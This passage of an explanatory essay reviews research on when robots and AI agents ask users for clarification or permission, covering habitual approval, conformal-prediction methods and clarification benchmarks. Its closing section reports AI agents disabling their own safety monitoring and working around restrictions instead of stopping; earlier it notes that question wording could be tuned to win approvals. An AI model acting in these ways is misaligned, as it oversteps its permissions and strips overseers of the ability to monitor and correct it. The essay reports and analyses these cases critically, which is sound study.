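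A user who chooses wrongly between similar options loses little. The user model in these simulations has the same form as IRD's, so in both, users make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. If users answered the carpet question according to this model, with a β of 0.1, asking would still be worth about 5.6. Other kinds of error don't become rarer as they become more serious.

### What the user thinks the alternatives are

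To interpret a choice, a robot has to know what the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts will conclude that they prefer to pay more for fewer peanuts.

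Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes across small grids containing lava. Each person chose the best route they had considered, but the robot interpreted the choice as if it came from a different set of routes. Usually the mismatch didn't change what the robot did. The worst results came when the person had overlooked the best route and had considered some routes that the robot left out. The mismatch then caused an average loss of 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's set included everything the person had considered. In some cases the person's choice was the worst route in the robot's set, so the robot concluded that the person wanted to cross lava when they wanted to avoid it. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming that people considered more options.

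When a robot shows someone two trajectories and asks which is better, it knows what the options were. A request for permission is less clear because it doesn't mention what happens if the user refuses. Suppose a user would tolerate some dirt. To them, the carpet route is worth 2, the detour is worth 4, and leaving the switch on is worth 0. If they don't know about the detour, they will let the robot cross the carpet, and the robot will wrongly conclude that they prefer the carpet route to the detour. It could avoid this mistake by mentioning the detour in its question.

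Refusals can be ambiguous too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another way to proceed after a user denies permission. This is helpful if the user objected only to that step, but it feels like overreach if they objected to the agent's goal. A user who keeps the robot off the carpet because someone is asleep in the room won't want it to move boxes there instead.

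### Questions the user cannot judge

A user can also approve something without understanding what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about how AI agents handle files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed the user a command but not its effect on their files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

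Saisubramanian and colleagues add that people may find it hard to judge a single action without seeing what the robot is doing overall. They simulated two users who answered honestly. The strict one rejected every action with a bad side effect, and the lenient one rejected only actions with severe side effects. The robot never learned about mild side effects from the lenient user and couldn't learn from the strict user which side effects were severe. A "yes" may therefore mean either that the user thinks the carpet will stay clean or that the user considers a little dirt too minor to refuse over.

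### Preferences the user has not formed

Assistance games assume that users already know what they want, but real people may have clear preferences about familiar situations and none yet about unfamiliar ones. Their answer to a general question is then a simplification, and asking whether they are sure won't reveal what it leaves out. For example, someone who says they want money will probably confirm it. A robot that takes this as their true reward will try to maximise money. If it treats the answer as a simplification, it can ask whether the person would still want a life with plenty of money but nothing to buy and no friends.

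People can also be wrong about preferences they do have. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) describes an earlier study in which people thought they wanted a self-driving car to drive the way they do, but actually preferred a more defensive car. A robot that had asked them directly would have learned the wrong driving style.

This is a reason to show users the result of a choice, as He and Dragan's robot does when it simulates new environments. It also limits when we can use the threshold of 0.18. If the user has no preference about the carpet until the robot asks, the answer has no earlier preference to match, so *e* is undefined. The robot can only check whether the user gives the same answer after seeing the dirt.

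### Whether the question can steer the answer

If people work out what they want while answering, the way a robot asks could affect what they decide. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested how much presentation matters. They taught all participants the same rewards in a delivery game on a grid, then asked them to compare pairs of short paths. The researchers could therefore attribute differences between groups to the training each group received or the way the choice was presented.

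A person can judge a path by the total reward it collects or by how close its decisions come to the best possible ones. These measures can conflict. For example, a vehicle that stops for coins may collect more reward in a short clip than one that heads straight for a much more valuable goal. The researchers displayed one of the two measures beside each path, without telling participants to use it. With about 40 people in each group, both displays significantly shifted answers towards the measure shown. Training people to use a measure also shifted answers towards it, but when participants trained on one game and answered questions about another, only training on total reward had a significant effect. Changing only the wording of the question "Which path do you prefer?" had significant effects for some measures and settings but not others.

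Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to use these effects to make people's answers fit the robot's user model, without changing what people want. But a designer could use the same techniques to get more permissions. "May I take the quick route?" and "May I drive over the carpet?" can describe the same trip, and a user who minds dirt may be more likely to agree to the first. A robot trained only to finish quickly would benefit from whichever wording got more approvals. A robot in an assistance game would have no incentive to mislead the user if its user model were correct, because doing so would lower the reward they share. In the study, presentation changed people's answers, but no robot chose its own wording to get a particular answer.

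### Habitual approval

Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of how carefully people read permission requests. Users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. This proves little by itself, because most of the commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything.

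Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also making the case for replacing these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Such a check can detect commands that would harm almost anyone, but it can't determine a particular user's preferences, such as whether they mind a dirty carpet.

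If users who mind dirt noticed the carpet question as rarely as the testers noticed the dangerous command, and everyone else said yes, a robot that asked and obeyed would end up with −4.2. A yes would only lower the probability that the user minds dirt from 0.3 to 0.27, so the robot should take the detour even with permission.

Longer-term data also suggest that habit plays a part. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared people's earlier and later reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. The typical submission didn't get smaller, and approval of code written by humans fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues favour habit and a growing workload as the explanation, though reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more.

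Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they gave up reviewing requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. A robot that infers what its user wants from a long record of approvals could therefore be learning mostly how tired or busy the user was.

Some users stop answering altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic found that 62% of its agent's users had bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some of these users may still be watching the work instead of approving each step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

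Fatigue doesn't explain every approval that looks careless. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of them outside its task. Participants who wrote rules in advance chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they left most decisions for later. Under those rules, 148 actions outside the task went ahead, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. Yet they saw only about 11 prompts each, while participants who were asked about every action saw 18 and let less through. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a user can welcome an action they didn't request.

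None of these studies establishes how many questions people will tolerate. But if early questions make people less careful later, each question has a drawback beyond the time it takes to answer. In the carpet example, if the refusal rate among users who mind falls from 17% to 5%, asking and obeying is worth about 1.6 less, which is more than the 1 the robot deducts for the question itself. Bıyık and colleagues allow for this by deducting more for a question when the user has already seen more similar ones.

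### Making questions easier to answer

Defenders of asking users questions can reply that many of these errors come from badly designed questions. Basu and colleagues had a robot show people two ways of driving, ask which they preferred, and then ask which feature mattered most, such as speed or distance from other cars. In a small pilot, people's choices were more reliable when the robot also asked about features (β, the measure of reliability, was 5.65 instead of 1.6). Part of the improvement may have come from how the robot chose the pairs, since it picked ones that differed in only a few features.

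Ten students then answered 20 questions of each kind. When they compared the driving styles the robot had learned, they chose the one based on the richer questions 74% of the time. They also said the extra questions were useful. However, like permission queries, the method needs features that people can understand.

An "I don't know" option can also help. Suppose half of all users don't know how the carpet will look afterwards and guess, so 25% of all answers are wrong. Asking is then worth about 2.9, less than the detour. If those users can say they don't know, and the robot then takes the detour, asking is worth 5.1. This works only if people recognise when they are guessing, and someone who approves requests out of habit may not.

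In simulations by Basu and colleagues, the probability that the robot assigned to rewards close to the true one rose from 0.6 to 0.8 when users could skip the question about features. But it fell to 0.23 when the robot also tried to predict which questions users would skip and chose its questions accordingly. The researchers suspect that this prediction works badly with their method of selecting questions, the older one that Bıyık and colleagues criticised.

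A robot can also tell the user what it is unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a robot that learns from demonstrations how to carry a mug across a table. If the demonstrations vary widely in their distance from a laptop, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't thinking about it. It tells the person that it is unsure how to handle that distance and asks for more demonstrations.

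Twelve people taught a physical Franka arm in this way. For comparison, they also gave demonstrations without guidance and after watching the robot perform the task using the reward it had learned so far. When the robot named the uncertain feature, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. It got worse in the other two conditions, by 0.018 and 0.016. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce reported effort, and only five of the 12 people preferred it.

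Most of the improvement came from how the robot interpreted the new demonstrations. After naming a feature, the robot assumed that people were concentrating on that feature and gave that part of their demonstrations more weight. Without this extra weight, the reward got worse by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. People reported concentrating on the named feature, so the robot's assumption was reasonable. But the researchers had told participants about all four goals beforehand and always had the robot name the right feature, so the study doesn't show whether a robot can find a preference that its user has forgotten to mention.

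### Answers compared with omissions

A robot arguably needs fewer assumptions to interpret an answer to a specific question than to interpret a gap in an objective. An IRD robot can't learn anything from a missing carpet penalty unless it knows which house the user tested, whether they watched the robot cross the carpet, and which other objectives they considered. A robot that asks about the carpet at least knows that it has raised the subject.

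Freedman and colleagues support part of this argument. A robot has to guess which alternatives a person considered when writing an objective, they point out, whereas in a comparison the robot supplies the alternatives. Their experiments used only simulated demonstrations, though, and don't show how much more accurate a robot becomes by asking. Merker and colleagues offer some evidence from real people that a robot can interpret a response better when it has told the person what to think about.

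The results from Anthropic's testers count against the argument, because users may not read a prompt that appears on the screen. In the carpet example, a missing penalty justifies crossing only if users who mind would write the right objective at least 82% of the time, and asking beats the detour only if at least 82% of answers are right. The better method therefore depends on whether the user is more likely to think about the carpet when writing the objective or when answering the question. Asking probably works better if the robot asks a single clear question, but it may not by the fifty-first prompt in a session. None of these studies measured both kinds of error in the same people.

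## Do current robots and AI agents ask when they should?

Programmers write the rules that trigger permission prompts. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language often has no such rule, so it has to detect unclear instructions itself. For example, if someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, it should recognise that the instruction doesn't specify which bowl to use.

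### How a robot can detect an unclear instruction

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo for this purpose. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then proposes four possible next actions. The system adds a fifth option, which is that the right action isn't on the list.
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and its probability for each letter becomes that option's score.
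3. The robot drops every option that scores below a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose between them.

The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past cases to turn a model's unreliable probabilities into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. The researchers collected 400 example scenarios and labelled the right action in each. For a target of 85%, the basic method ranks the scenarios by the probability the model gave to the right action, highest first, and sets the threshold at the 341st probability. A new scenario of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in this ranking, so the chance that its right action meets the threshold is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. Ren and colleagues set a slightly stricter threshold, so that the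 target holds for 99% of the sets of examples they might have collected.

The method doesn't need a model with well-calibrated confidence. With a worse model, the robot asks for help more often but doesn't fail more often. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the last two answer letters whatever they stood for, yet the planner using it still chose correctly in 87% of cases. It needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a better model, PaLM-2L.

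### What the guarantee leaves out

The 85% is an average over scenarios like the examples. If one instruction in 20 involves a carpet, a robot could get every one of those wrong and still meet its target, as long as it did well enough on the rest. The guarantee doesn't cover a household whose habits differ from those in the examples.

Like any other confidence threshold, this one also ignores how much damage a mistake would do, so the robot would treat the heirloom and an ordinary carpet alike. Conformal prediction improves on an arbitrary threshold only by tying the threshold to a success rate.

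Ren and colleagues state three further conditions: the text must describe the scene completely, the robot must be able to carry out the action it chooses, and the person must answer correctly. The second condition failed in their tests. A mobile robot in an office kitchen had a target success rate of 85%, and its planner chose correctly in 87% of trials, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. It asked for help in 67% of trials. If the person had picked the wrong option one time in ten, the planner's success rate would have fallen by up to 7 percentage points, putting it below the target too.

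In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked sweets, but the robot knew only some of these preferences. Over 50 trials, it finished 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked the person questions. It asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method with the same planning success asked in every trial.

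A robot that asks often isn't necessarily being cautious. *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of ambiguous kitchen tasks for testing methods of deciding when to ask, sets the ideal rate of asking at zero when the missing detail concerns safety. For example, a robot should know without asking not to put a metal bowl in the microwave. But a robot that never asks about anything also scores perfectly on these tasks, so they can't show on their own whether a robot has good judgement or failed to notice the ambiguity.

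### Later tests on physical robots

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses the gap between choosing an action and being able to perform it. The system samples ten possible movements for a Franka arm, predicts the result of each, and describes the results in words. A model that handles both images and text then selects one of the descriptions or "none of the above". Conformal prediction again determines which options remain. If several do, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take the controls and demonstrate a correction, which it later learns from.

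The system also infers what the user might mean before it decides whether to ask. For example, one instruction was to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand. If all ten sampled movements go to the right-hand hole, a model that picks the best match will choose that hole confidently. Yuan and colleagues have the model list possible intentions first, including that the user may be left-handed. When they told the model to reason step by step instead, it overestimated the ambiguity and in some cases asked nearly every time.

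Researchers tested a robot arm on 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions to put a cup in one of two bins.

| System | Succeeded | Acted wrongly | Correctly asked for physical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system without calibration | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| Calibrated system that asks questions | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| The same system after learning from corrections | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Learning from corrections raised the success rate, but the robot also stopped asking for physical help and acted wrongly in four trials, up from two. An increase of two trials is too small to establish a trend, but the success rate alone would not show this kind of change.

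A person had to step in for 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when someone watched throughout and intervened at will. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as one step, so the 6% figure leaves out most of the time spent reading and answering questions. They also drew the test and calibration instructions from the same list, so the results give little evidence of how the robot would handle a user who phrases things differently.

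*Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) trains a robot to hold a conversation instead of calculating a threshold. Its small planning model learned from 1,150 synthetic dialogues, each with one to three questions. The researchers then tested an xArm 7 robot on 11 tasks, with 20 trials of each. Every instruction was ambiguous, such as "put the fruit on the plate" when there was more than one fruit. The robot resolved the ambiguity and completed the task in 82.7% of trials. Models from the same family without this training, including one with 36 times as many parameters, resolved the ambiguity poorly unless the researchers explicitly told them to look for it and ask. Because every instruction needed a question, the trials didn't test whether the robot would act without asking when an instruction was clear.

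Some robots try to infer missing information and ask the user only if that fails. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) tested this approach on 60 ambiguous requests. The system inferred the missing information correctly in 35 cases, flagged its uncertainty in 16 and failed in nine. It therefore didn't flag about a third of the requests it couldn't resolve, which would be a serious problem in an operating theatre.

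None of these robots checks whether its question is easy to answer. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) addresses this. When a user asks for a book and there are several, the system looks for the visual property that would narrow down the options most. If two properties are equally informative, it asks about the one that people find easier to remember, based on a survey of 1,200 people. For example, it might ask whether the user wants the red, orange or white book. In tests with crowdworkers on 120 photographed scenes, the system identified the right object 88.5% of the time. The tests didn't require a robot to fetch anything, and they excluded objects that the vision model had failed to detect.

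### Questions compared with written instructions

These tests compare robots that ask with robots that don't, but a user could also avoid most questions by writing better instructions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared asking questions with having users write instructions, using GPT-4 and 388 real participants. Each participant had preferences about one of three things: which articles to read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a website should accept.

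Some participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. Others spent five minutes with GPT-4, which asked yes-or-no questions, asked open questions, or made up examples for them to judge. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers in new cases, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to the person's actual answer.

The interactive methods beat the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three subjects, although the result for stealing bread wasn't statistically significant. Participants generally found answering questions less mentally demanding than writing, or about as demanding.

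For email addresses, the written paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". A robot that treated that paragraph as a complete specification would have enforced a rule its user didn't hold. The concrete example revealed this problem, which inverse reward design tries to solve by inference.

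Li and colleagues also compared the later judgements of people who had answered questions with those of people who had only written a paragraph. They found no sign that the questions had shifted anyone's preferences, which is mildly reassuring because presentation easily changed people's answers in the delivery game. However, the participants had set aside five minutes to describe what they wanted, whereas someone who has handed a job to a robot expects to be doing something else.

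Some AI agents spend half an hour or so researching a topic and writing a report, so a misunderstanding at the start can waste the whole run. In a more recent comparison, *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to question the user first and then write a fuller request for the research agent. This improved the reports, and it helped more when the research agent was more capable, presumably because a better agent can do more with a precise request.

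Luo and colleagues used simulated users and derived some of those users' wishes from the rubrics for grading research reports. A good question could therefore reveal what the graders would look for. Real users might not know they wanted those things until they read the report.

When a user could have given a complete instruction, asking questions can work almost as well. The *Ask-to-Clarify* robot succeeded about as often when it clarified ambiguous instructions through conversation as when the researchers gave it the full instruction at the start. But it only had to choose between a few visible objects, which one or two answers can settle. In the ADAPT breakfast tests, each user had about a dozen preferences, and the best system that asked questions still did worse than a planner that knew them all.

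### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

An online shopping agent may have low confidence because there are hundreds of similar shirts, or because the user asked for a shirt without mentioning a size. It should search more carefully in the first case and ask in the second. Many agents report a single confidence figure, which is low in both cases and so can't be used to tell them apart.

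In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tells the agent to score, at every step, its confidence in its next action and how incomplete the request seems. The incompleteness score runs from 0 for a complete request to 1 for one that lacks critical details. If it is 0.5 or more, the agent has to ask a clarifying question.

Matsnev tested five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, with 100 tasks for each method in each setting. Half of the tasks had details removed. If the agent asked about one of these tasks, a simulated user supplied the complete request. The table shows the two-figure method's results.

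| Model | Shopping: incomplete requests it asked about | Shopping: tasks it asked about that were incomplete | Household: incomplete requests it asked about | Household: tasks it asked about that were incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10.5% | 26.7% | 48.4% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 70.0% | 54.7% | 92.9% | 59.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 82.9% | 69.4% | 60.9% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51.1% | 50.0% | 74.2% | 56.1% |
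| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.5% | 24.5% | 72.9% | 71.4% |

An agent that asked at random would be right about half the time, because half of the requests were incomplete. In the shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B were right less often than that. GPT-5.1 seldom asked, and when it did, the request was usually complete. In the household tasks, GPT-5.1 was nearly always right when it asked, but it didn't ask in half of the cases where it should have. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the exact figures matter less than how much they vary between models, and between tasks for the same model.

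The method still scored 73% better than a single confidence figure on the household tasks, averaged over the five models. The score combines the two kinds of percentage in the table. But models use the scale differently. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, DeepSeek's combined score improved, while GPT-5.1 asked questions on only 3.7% of the incomplete household requests. A developer would have to recalibrate the threshold for each new model.

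Reporting its own doubts also seems to distract an agent slightly. Across five sets of tasks, three of which had no details deliberately removed, the average success rate was 28.6% when the agent reported one confidence figure and 27.0% when it reported two. In some failed runs, the agent reasoned at length about whether the request was complete and then gave little thought to what to do.

### Asking the user or checking the world

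Even when an agent correctly notices that it lacks information, the user may be the wrong one to ask. Someone who wants to move to a later flight knows what they mean by "later" but shouldn't have to look up a ticket number that the airline's system already has. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 19,022 steps from simulated customer-service tasks. The information at issue was about the world, such as the state of a booking or the company's rules, in 89.1% of the steps and about what the user wanted in the other 10.9%.

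Their system, PROUR, separates the two by imagining several versions of the user's goal and estimating what the agent would do under each one. It then calculates

doubt about the user = H(average action probabilities) − average of H(action probabilities under one goal)

doubt about the world = average of H(action probabilities under one goal)

H is entropy, as before, and the first formula has the same form as the measure that Active IRD uses to choose questions. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to its user minding a dirty carpet and not minding. It would take the detour in the first case and the carpet route in the second, so its doubt about the user is 1 bit and its doubt about the world is 0. Suppose instead that the carpet doesn't matter, but one of two doors is unlocked and the robot considers each equally likely. Whatever the user wants, the robot is equally unsure which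 door to try. Its doubt about the user is 0 and its doubt about the world is 1 bit, so it should try the doors.

PROUR asks the user a question if its uncertainty about what they meant is above a threshold. Otherwise, if its uncertainty about the world is high enough, it checks records and rules without changing anything. It addresses uncertainty about the user first because the facts worth checking may depend on what the user meant. Like Zhang and colleagues' robot, it has no reason to ask about a preference that wouldn't affect its next action. It also ignores how harmful a wrong action would be, as KnowNo does.

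The researchers tested it on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks with simulated users. The agent was a small model, Qwen3-8B.

| Version | Average success rate | Questions to the user per task | Checks per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 17.4% | – | – |
| Only asks the user | 25.2% | 2.0 | – |
| Only checks the world | 22.9% | – | 8.5 |
| PROUR | 28.2% | 2.2 | 4.8 |

On the retail tasks, the version that only gathered more facts did slightly worse than the original agent, so the extra facts did not replace knowing what the customer wanted. PROUR raised the success rate of a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 37.1% to 48.2%.

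The 89.1% figure reflects the kind of work, since companies keep records of orders and flights. In Liu and colleagues' coding sessions, the project contained only 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. A household robot can see whether a carpet is clean, but it probably can't find a record of whether anyone minds if it's dirty.

A question can also sound sensible but be useless. Deng and colleagues trained one version of their question-asking model to score well with a language model that judged the quality of its questions. The agents it assisted succeeded in 13.2% of tasks, compared with 15.4% without any questions. Developers who rate an agent's questions by how helpful they look could therefore make the agent worse.

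### Coding agents and agents in use

A coding agent may fail because it never found out what the client wanted, or because it found out and then wrote faulty code. *SWE-Clar* (2026) measures the two separately. It tests nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 100 tasks that require building new software from incomplete requirements. Each agent first questions a client simulated by GPT-5.6 Luna, which is also one of the nine models tested. The agent then has to answer questions about the requirements, and its software has to pass acceptance tests. The researchers can compare the answers and test results for each requirement.

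Benchmarks like this one give the agent a separate stage for questions. In real use, an agent has to decide whether to interrupt a job that it could continue. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) reports that on the most complex tasks, Anthropic's coding agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. These questions are a large part of how people keep control of long tasks. But a count of questions doesn't show how many were necessary or how often the agent should have asked and didn't. To measure that, researchers would need to know what each user wanted, which is why they rely so heavily on simulated users.

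In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI's agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. The same month, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

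OpenAI's agents inferred permission that nobody had given. Zhang and colleagues' permission rule would have required them to ask, and someone could have refused. The two cases don't show how often agents make this mistake, or whether these agents were unsure of anything they could have resolved by asking. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for either case.

The incidents with Claude are a different kind of failure. An agent that works around a restriction doesn't necessarily lack information about what it may do, because the restriction already specifies that. KnowNo, PROUR and Matsnev's method make an agent ask when it is unsure, but they wouldn't stop one that is confident it may proceed, or one that carries on after meeting a restriction.
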